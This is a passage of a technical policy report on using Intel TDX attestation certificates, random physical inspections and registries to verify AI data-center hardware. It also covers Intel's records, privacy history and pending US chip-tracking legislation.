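4. The laptop verifies the quote with data downloaded from Intel that morning, then compares the PPID with the list.
5. The inspector opens the case, counts the GPUs, records their serial numbers and seals the case.

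With its network cables unplugged, the server cannot relay the random number to another machine over the data center's network, but it could still answer with a key stolen from another server. The operator has to store the PCK certificate on the server beforehand, because the server cannot reach a central cache while disconnected.

If two inspectors need half an hour per server, 300 servers take 150 hours, or two working days for ten pairs.

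In March, 293 of the 300 servers return valid quotes with PPIDs that match the list. Four are switched off, and three are running with TDX disabled.

### How much 300 checks can find

Suppose a share *f* of the servers is wrongly declared, for example because their PPIDs are not on the list. A random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

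*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the servers are wrongly declared, an inspector who checks 300 servers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongly declared server (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>).

| Wrongly declared servers | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 (1%) | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10% | 26% | 63% |

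The formula allows the same server to be picked twice. Never repeating a server raises the chance of detection slightly, by a fraction of a percentage point at 300 checks. The size of the site hardly matters either. At a site with 100,000 servers, 300 checks would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one server from a 1% share, so sampling is especially useful at large sites.

The smaller the share *f* of servers that are wrongly declared, the more checks the inspector needs to find one. A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 3/*f* checks. If *f* is 0.1%, that is 3,000 checks, or about 2,600 if no server is checked twice. Even if all 300 checks succeed, the operator could plausibly have just under 100 wrongly declared servers, with almost 800 GPUs.

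Checking one server per rack takes more walking than checking whole racks, but it is more likely to find an unlisted server. Suppose the inspector instead used the 300 checks on all four servers in each of 75 racks. If the operator had put its 100 unlisted servers together in 25 racks, the inspector would have only about a 53% chance of picking at least one of those racks.

### Who chooses the servers

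The formula works only if the inspector chooses at random from the machines physically present. If the operator chose them, it could present 300 properly declared servers, and even 3,000 checks might find nothing.

The operator also should not learn in advance which servers the inspector will check. If 100 servers are unlisted, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. An operator who saw the selection the night before would need to replace only those three.

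Choosing servers at random from the operator's list would not work, because an unlisted server could never be chosen. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers and that the operator give access to them. This suits the proposal's purpose, which is to detect tampering with chips at known locations, but it would not find chips that the operator had never declared.

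The inspector can use the list to find the opposite error, a declared server that is no longer there. Auditors often check warehouse stock in both directions, from the shelves to the records and from the records to the shelves. The inspector could do the same by picking another 300 PPIDs from the list and asking the operator to take them to each server. If the operator had sold 100 of its declared servers, this check would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

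Neither sample covers a room the inspector never enters. Electricity use could give a rough indication of hidden machines. NVIDIA says one of these servers uses about 24 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 240 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling and separate network equipment. If an independent meter showed 300 megawatts going to the servers, the regulator would have reason to look for about 2,500 more. A hundred extra servers would add only 2.4 megawatts, which would be hard to notice at a site where the load varies with the work.

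### The regulator's four questions

| Question | The certificate chain alone | A registry or endorsement | A physical visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the same server as before? | A working key goes with this PPID | An earlier record to compare it with | The same chassis, with its seal intact |
| Who owns it? | Nothing | An owner or operator, on the issuer's word | Who controls the room |
| Where is it? | Nothing | A region or site on a certain date, if the issuer records one | The exact rack on the day of the visit |
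| Are servers missing from the list? | Nothing | Servers that appear in one record but not another | Unlisted machines in the rooms visited |

A visit helps least with ownership. The inspector can see who has the keys to the building, but the regulator needs contracts and invoices to establish legal ownership.

A visit is most useful for checking where the servers are, because monthly quotes from all 10,000 would show only that their keys still worked.

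### Servers that do not answer

Seven of the 300 servers could not return a quote at first. That alone is not evidence of cheating, because someone may have missed a setting on a new server or lost it during a repair. Intel's guide to setting up TDX lists several BIOS settings that the operator must set correctly, including one for memory encryption. The operator also has to add options to the Linux startup command that the supported systems do not include by default.

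But if the inspector accepts this explanation and moves on, the operator can easily cheat. The operator could disable TDX on its 100 unlisted servers and give the same explanation whenever the inspector checked one of them. The inspector should therefore count a server that does not respond as unresolved and stay with it until it does.

In March, the operator restarts the three servers with TDX enabled. They return quotes, and all three PPIDs are on the list. An unlisted server that had never been registered with Intel would have had no PCK certificate. The operator would have had to register it while the inspector waited, and its PPID would not have been on the list.

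Of the four servers that were off, three start normally and pass. The fourth has a broken motherboard and cannot produce a quote, so the inspector records its serial numbers, seals it and plans to check it again in September.

An operator could enable TDX only when an inspector comes. The inspector could still recognize the server, because the quote would contain its PPID. But the regulator would have no evidence of what the server had been running for the past six months.

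### The visit in September

If the inspector picked another 300 servers at random, only about nine would be from the March sample. The inspector therefore also returns to 100 of the March servers to check whether their seals are intact.

Of the 300 newly picked servers, 290 have the PPIDs on the original list. Seven have new PPIDs that the operator reported after repairs. The other three have new PPIDs that the operator did not report.

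An SGX factory reset, a processor swap, or a different server in the same place could explain each of the three unreported changes. The inspector cannot tell which from the certificates. Matching chassis serial numbers would suggest the servers are the same, although someone could move a label. If one of the sealed servers from March had a new PPID and an intact seal, a reset would be the likely explanation, because the operator can do a reset without opening the case.

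Three servers out of 300 is 1%, which suggests that about 100 servers at the site have unreported new PPIDs. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 290. The regulator could narrow this down by requesting a quote from every server and comparing the PPIDs with the list.

A processor swap can also leave the PPID unchanged if Intel approves the new processor. The inspector would notice a broken seal on a server from the March sample, but could easily miss the swap on any other server.

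The operator could also move servers out in April and bring them back in August. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends inspections at short notice and random times, which would make this riskier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring the entrances through which equipment passes, as the START nuclear arms treaty did, and installing cameras that show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies chips. It rates entrance monitoring as highly feasible within two years.

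Cameras would cover the months between inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says regulators could carry out physical inspections now, but notes that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and continuous monitoring to catch active deception. The framework's designers consider its highest levels not yet feasible.

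### GPUs moved away from an unchanged processor

Suppose that in May the operator removes all eight GPUs from each of 100 servers, leaves the Intel processors in place and moves the 800 GPUs to another building. The monthly quotes still arrive with the right PPIDs and valid signatures. A registry lookup or ownership endorsement gives the same result as before, because both identify only the Intel platform.

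Opening 300 cases in September gives the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one of these servers. Opening only 30 would reduce the chance to 26%.

NVIDIA's data center GPUs have their own identities and can sign statements about themselves, with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA instead of Intel. A customer who wants to check both the processor and the GPU has to use two attestation services, except on servers with TDX and H100 GPUs, where Intel and NVIDIA have combined the two checks into one. Even if both chips are genuine, they may be in different machines, as in the TEE.fail attack.

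NVIDIA also has a system for tracking its customers' GPUs, called Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the service, a small program on each server sends data to NVIDIA's cloud. The service keeps an inventory of the GPUs and uses NVIDIA's attestation service to check them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI computing to use the service to prove where their GPUs are. An inspector with access to this inventory could compare it with the GPU serial numbers from the visit. The inventory would not connect a GPU to a PPID unless the operator or NVIDIA also recorded which server held the GPU.

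### Whether Intel's chain can vouch for a GPU

A PCK certificate has no field for a GPU, but a TDX quote could identify one indirectly through TDX Connect. This extension lets a trust domain use a device such as a GPU directly.

Without TDX Connect, a trust domain treats every attached device as untrusted and has to exchange data with it through memory the host can read, so the software encrypts the data first. TDX Connect encrypts the link between processor and device in hardware and lets the device access the trust domain's private memory. The trust domain therefore has to identify the device.

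Intel (2025) describes how the trust domain finds out, and Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023) explains how a remote verifier could check the result. Together they give the following procedure:

1. The TDX module opens an encrypted session with a security component inside the GPU.
2. The GPU sends its certificate chain and signed measurements of its firmware and settings.
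3. The TDX module stores a hash of this data, and the host software passes the data to the trust domain. By comparing hashes, the trust domain can detect any change the host made.
4. The trust domain decides whether to accept the GPU. Until it does, the GPU cannot access private memory.
5. The trust domain adds the GPU's certificate chain to one of its measurement registers and keeps a log of what it added.
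6. The quoting enclave signs a quote that covers the register. The regulator compares the log with the register, then traces the GPU's certificates to the GPU manufacturer's root.

Intel's signature would then show that a trust domain on the server with this PPID had recorded this GPU. The regulator would also have to trust the GPU's manufacturer and the software in the trust domain, since that software writes the record. The regulator could use the measurements in the quote to check that software.

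The regulator would need stricter rules than most customers. A customer may accept any genuine GPU, and Intel's white paper makes recording the individual device's certificate chain optional. The regulator would have to require that record, because otherwise the operator could swap one GPU for another of the same model. The regulator should also require fresh evidence, because the host can store the GPU's statement from when it first connected and reuse it later. To get fresh evidence, the trust domain can have the GPU sign new measurements together with a random number.

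Even then, the quote would cover only GPUs that the host had assigned to that trust domain. The host can disconnect a GPU from a trust domain at any time, so the operator could remove all eight GPUs an hour after the check. The regulator could count all eight only if trust domains were using them at the same time.

TDX Connect does not yet appear ready for this use. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, Intel employee AnandP announced hardware support on many Xeon 6 processors. But Intel's current guide for operators mentions TDX Connect only as a topic it may cover later. According to Intel's list of TDX documents, the specification of the commands that software uses to control TDX Connect was still open for community review in September 2026. For now, an inspector who wants to know which GPUs are in a server should open the case.

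### Which AI servers have Intel processors

The inspection depends on the Intel processors that run each server's operating system and send work to its GPUs. A server with a non-Intel host processor has no PCK certificate, even if it has the same GPUs.

Intel processors are common in DGX servers, the complete eight-GPU machines that NVIDIA sells under its own name. AMD has supplied the host processor only once, for the DGX A100 in 2020, according to CRN's *Nvidia To Use Intel Xeon 6 CPUs For DGX Rubin NVL8 Systems*. A specification sheet from the server vendor Exxact (2025) lists two Intel Xeon Platinum 8570 processors for the DGX B200, and NVIDIA lists the Xeon 6776P for the DGX B300. Other manufacturers build servers around HGX, NVIDIA's eight-GPU board, and Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) includes one with two Xeon 6700 processors. These Intel processors all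 belong to generations that support TDX.

NVIDIA also makes its own Arm-based host processors, Grace and Vera, and uses them in its largest systems. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each fill a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors.

Vera is now spreading to smaller machines. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Supports Intel Xeon 6 as Host CPU Option* (2026), the HGX version of the Rubin NVL8 comes with Vera, while the DGX version has Xeon 6. Martin's *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (2026) reports that Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others will also sell standard GPU servers with Vera in the first half of 2027. One NVIDIA partner told Martin that business customers may be slow to adopt them because many are used to Intel and AMD processors.

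| Server | GPUs | Host processor | Can have a PCK certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | 8 Blackwell | Intel Xeon Platinum 8570 | Yes |
| DGX B300 | 8 Blackwell Ultra | Intel Xeon 6776P | Yes |
| Supermicro 4U server with HGX B300 | 8 Blackwell Ultra | Intel Xeon 6700 series | Yes |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 Rubin | Intel Xeon 6776P | Yes |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 with Vera | 8 Rubin | NVIDIA Vera (Arm) | No |
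| GB200 NVL72 | 72 Blackwell | NVIDIA Grace (Arm) | No |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 Blackwell Ultra | NVIDIA Grace (Arm) | No |
| Vera RTX Pro servers, due in 2027 | RTX Pro Blackwell | NVIDIA Vera (Arm) | No |
| Google's G4 machines | RTX Pro Blackwell | AMD | No |

These product documents do not give sales figures, so a regulator cannot use them to work out what share of the world's AI computing power is in servers with Intel host processors. Counting product models would be misleading, since one NVL72 rack has as many GPUs as nine DGX servers.

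Registering only Intel servers would also give operators a reason to buy other kinds. The regulator could use AMD's chip identifiers and certificates for AMD servers, but it would need a third system for Arm servers, probably one based on the GPUs.

Even on Intel servers, the present arrangement will eventually change. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after Diamond Rapids, a coming generation of Xeon processors. It will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TDX will continue, but an SGX enclave signs today's TDX quotes, so later processors will need another way to sign them, which Intel's proposed quoting extension for the TDX module could provide. A registry built around today's PCK certificates should work for the imaginary site's Xeon 6 servers for several years, but the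 regulator may need a different procedure for their replacements.

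## Intel's records and a government's access to them

The inspector at the imaginary data center needed the operator to open the doors and start the servers. If an operator refused, a government could go to Intel instead. Suppose a US agency has an old quote from server A and knows the PPID. It wants to find out which processors are in the server, who bought them, and who registered the server and from where.

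### What Intel could connect to a PPID

Intel can probably identify server A's two processors, because it learns at registration which two share the server's platform keys. For an older single-package server, Intel may not need a registration, since it could presumably calculate the PPID from its copy of the processor's root key.

An agency would also want the serial number printed on the processor, because warranty and repair records use it. Intel doesn't say whether its registration database includes the printed number. Its factory records might link that number to entries in the database.

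Finding the buyer would take more steps, because most operators buy servers from a server manufacturer and have no contract with Intel for the processors. Intel might be able to show which manufacturer it shipped both processors to. The agency would then have to ask that manufacturer who bought the server, and ask the buyer whether they still had the server.

If a server's operator used an account with Intel's certificate service, that account could offer a quicker way to identify the operator. Intel's terms of use for its SGX and TDX services require every account to have a valid customer email address (Intel, 2023). A subscriber's certificate request contains both the subscription key and the encrypted PPID, which Intel decrypts. Intel therefore briefly has both, but the terms do not cover whether it stores them together.

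Every request also comes from a network address. Intel's *Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the company may infer a location from such an address, and that it uses addresses to measure use of its services and diagnose server problems. The Registration Service gives each request a random ID for troubleshooting, and the ID would be of little use unless Intel kept some record of requests. The terms of use give no retention period.

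| What the agency wants | Can Intel link it to the PPID? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The processors in the server | Yes, at registration | How long Intel keeps the match after an indirect registration |
| Their printed serial numbers | Probably, using factory records | Whether Intel stores them in the registration database |
| The first buyer of the processors | Possibly | Whether Intel tracks single processors to a customer |
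| The server's current owner | Not from registration alone | Who bought the server later |
| An account | Only if the request included a subscription key | Whether Intel stores the key with the PPID |
| A network address | While it handles the request | How long Intel keeps its logs |

According to the privacy notice, Intel shares personal information when the law requires it or in response to legal process. A company's server identifier may not count as personal information, so the notice may not apply to it. A US agency could still try to get the records with a subpoena or a court order. A foreign government would probably have to ask the US authorities for help or put pressure on a local Intel subsidiary. The terms of use put disputes with users under US and Delaware law, but that clause doesn't determine which governments can demand records.

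### How little Intel sees of daily use

Intel has few records of what a server does after registration, so a government could obtain little about this from Intel through a legal order. Most cloud providers download their certificates in bulk, as Johnson and colleagues note, and their servers then use the cached copies.

Suppose server A runs for five years and sends a regulator one quote a month. Intel sees none of those 60 quotes. It receives a new manifest only after some TCB recoveries, so even at two a year, it would receive about ten after the first registration. With offline registration, the server would not send even those itself. The operator could sell the server or move it abroad between manifests without Intel noticing.

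Intel's records would be more useful for checking an operator's declaration. If one account had registered 10,400 PPIDs and the operator had declared 10,000 servers, the regulator would have reason to ask about the extra 400. Some could be old PPIDs from before a factory reset, and others could belong to scrapped machines. If there were no extra PPIDs, the declaration could still be incomplete, because the operator could have registered some servers anonymously or, if it didn't need attestation for them, not registered them at all.

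### The Pentium III serial number

Intel has already had one public fight over a hardware identifier. In January 1999, it announced that every Pentium III, its next PC processor, would have a unique 96-bit serial number that any program could read. Intel expected online shops to use the number as an extra check on customers, and companies to use it to keep track of their PCs.

Privacy groups objected that the number would also let websites track people. Every site that persuaded a visitor to run its software would receive the same number, so two sites could compare records and recognize a computer even if its owner had given them different names. Within days, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International called for a boycott.

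Intel had planned to leave the number on by default, but switched the default to off after the boycott call. Then the German magazine *c't* reported that software could turn the number back on without the owner noticing. The Center for Democracy and Technology complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. In November 1999, a technology panel of the European Parliament asked members to consider legal measures to keep the chips out of Europeans' computers. In April 2000, Intel said it would leave the number out of its next generation of processors, which became the Pentium 4.

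The security expert Bruce Schneier objected instead that the number would not work as a check on identity. A shop could read it only through software on the customer's own computer, and the customer could change that software to report any number.

DCAP solves Schneier's problem, since a fresh quote shows that someone has access to the key that belongs with the PPID. This makes the PPID much better evidence for a regulator than the Pentium III number was, and also a more reliable way for other people to track a machine. However, the PPID is harder to get, because ordinary programs cannot read it from the processor. The machines are also mostly company servers, so tracking them reveals less about individuals.

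### The inventory number in Xeon processors

Many Intel Xeon processors since about 2013 have a 64-bit number that identifies the chip, called the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN). Only the operating system or other highly privileged software can read it, and only if the BIOS allows it. Data centers can use it to find the processor that caused a hardware fault.

The PPIN has caused much less controversy, although some privacy-minded users have noticed it. In *CPU serial numbers*, a thread on the forum of the anonymity-focused operating system Whonix, a participant proposed testing whether software in a virtual machine could read the number, presumably because it could identify the physical computer an otherwise anonymous user was on.

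| | Pentium III serial number | PPIN | PPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 96 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits |
| What it identifies | One processor | One processor | One processor, or one assembled server |
| Who can read it | Any program, if it is on | Privileged software, if the BIOS allows it | Anyone with the PCK certificate |
| What the owner can do | Turn it off | Block access to it | Replace it with a factory reset on newer servers |
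| Does Intel sign it? | No | No | Yes, in the certificate |

If the inspector had recorded every server's PPINs in March, they could have used matching PPINs in September as evidence that an unreported new PPID came from a factory reset rather than a processor swap. They could also have used PPINs to detect a processor replaced through Add Package, which leaves the PPID unchanged.

But Schneier's objection applies to the PPIN. Nothing signs the number, so an operator's software could report whatever value the inspector expected. To prevent this, the inspector would have to start the server from a trusted drive and make sure no hypervisor was running underneath, which is practical for a few hundred servers during a visit but not for monthly remote checks.

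### Proposals and laws for tracking AI hardware

Most proposals for oversight through hardware concern the GPUs. Two American think tanks published influential ones in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed building security features into data center AI chips so that governments could enforce rules about their use. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* described chips that need a renewed license to keep working, and chips that connect only to a fixed group of other chips. Both are recommendations with no legal force, and a registry of Intel host processors would be a separate project.

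The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China, is closer to becoming law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. A House committee approved it 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

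Under that text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export or move within a foreign country. It lists several acceptable kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular attestations by a reliable company that all its products are accounted for
- location checks in which the product answers a signal from a trusted server
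- other methods that Commerce finds convincing

An attestation here is a company's assurance, unrelated to a TDX quote. The location check relies on the speed of light. If the trusted server gets a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away.

Huizenga's text explicitly excludes central processing units, so it would not cover a Xeon sold by itself. It covers whole computers in certain export-control categories, including servers with advanced AI GPUs. Commerce could therefore, in principle, accept evidence from a server's Xeon as part of a mechanism for the whole machine, but it would need further evidence that the GPUs were still inside. The bill would exempt servers in the United States, so it would not help a regulator inspect an American data center.

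The amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported product's location and current user. The record would resemble the registry discussed here but would list AI chips and the computers containing them. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal experience, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would give operators time to move chips before a visit.

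The chip bill is not yet law. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but in November the chip bill was still one of three under consideration for the Senate's version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, but it does not list them. Rehman expected the final text of the defense bill in December. If the President signed it that month with Huizenga's wording, the requirement could start as late as December 2027.

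### Is a working system worth the dependence on Intel?

The debate over GPU tracking shows why an existing system is attractive. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, without putting anything in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this".

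Part of this argument does not apply to PCK certificates, because they are already in use and a regulator can check them independently. The certificates do not resolve the association's doubts about determining location, which is the hardest part of the bill.

The main argument against relying on Intel's signature is that it is only as trustworthy as Intel. Sharemind points out that a verifier has to trust the company to store its signing keys securely and use them only as documented. If Intel, or someone who could compel Intel, used those keys to certify a server that did not exist, quotes attributed to that server would pass every check. Websites face the same risk from dishonest certificate authorities, and browsers reduce it by requiring public logs of new certificates. A similar log for PCK certificates would help foreign regulators notice a suspicious certificate, but it would have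 to hide the PPIDs to avoid giving everyone a list of certified servers worldwide.

China has expressed distrust of American chips. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, a government-backed industry group, accused Intel of building backdoors into its processors and called for a security review. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Intel's ties to Washington became closer in August 2025, when the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company.

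A foreign regulator could lose access to Intel's services under its terms of use. Intel can end anyone's access at any time, at its sole discretion, and users must follow US export controls and sanctions. A regulator that lost access could still get the signed revocation lists from someone else, but it could not make Intel investigate a stolen key.

Intel also gives no assurance that the services' output is accurate. It limits its liability to $100 or whatever the user paid in the previous six months, so an operator that lost its license because of a wrong revocation would be unlikely to recover much from Intel. The terms allow operators to use the output only in their own internal attestation service. Read literally, this restriction might stop an operator from giving a regulator its certificate files, although quotes routinely contain the same certificates. A regulator should have either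 Intel's written permission or a law that clearly requires operators to share the files.

Registering servers with another service would still depend on Intel, because the processors' registration certificates would come from Intel. Two governments that distrusted each other also could not each run their own service for the same machine.

The other objection is that a registry would make servers easier for others to trace. Intel recognized this risk when it restricted access to the PPID in its earlier design, and its employees have since warned similarly about the PIID. A list connecting PPIDs to owners and buildings would be valuable to competitors and to attackers looking for a particular company's machines.

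A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping its list secret and allowing operators to send quotes only to the regulator's computers. These measures would not protect an operator outside the US from a US court order for Intel's records. The operator could reduce the information Intel keeps by using indirect registration from an offline data center, but its own government could then also learn less from Intel's records.
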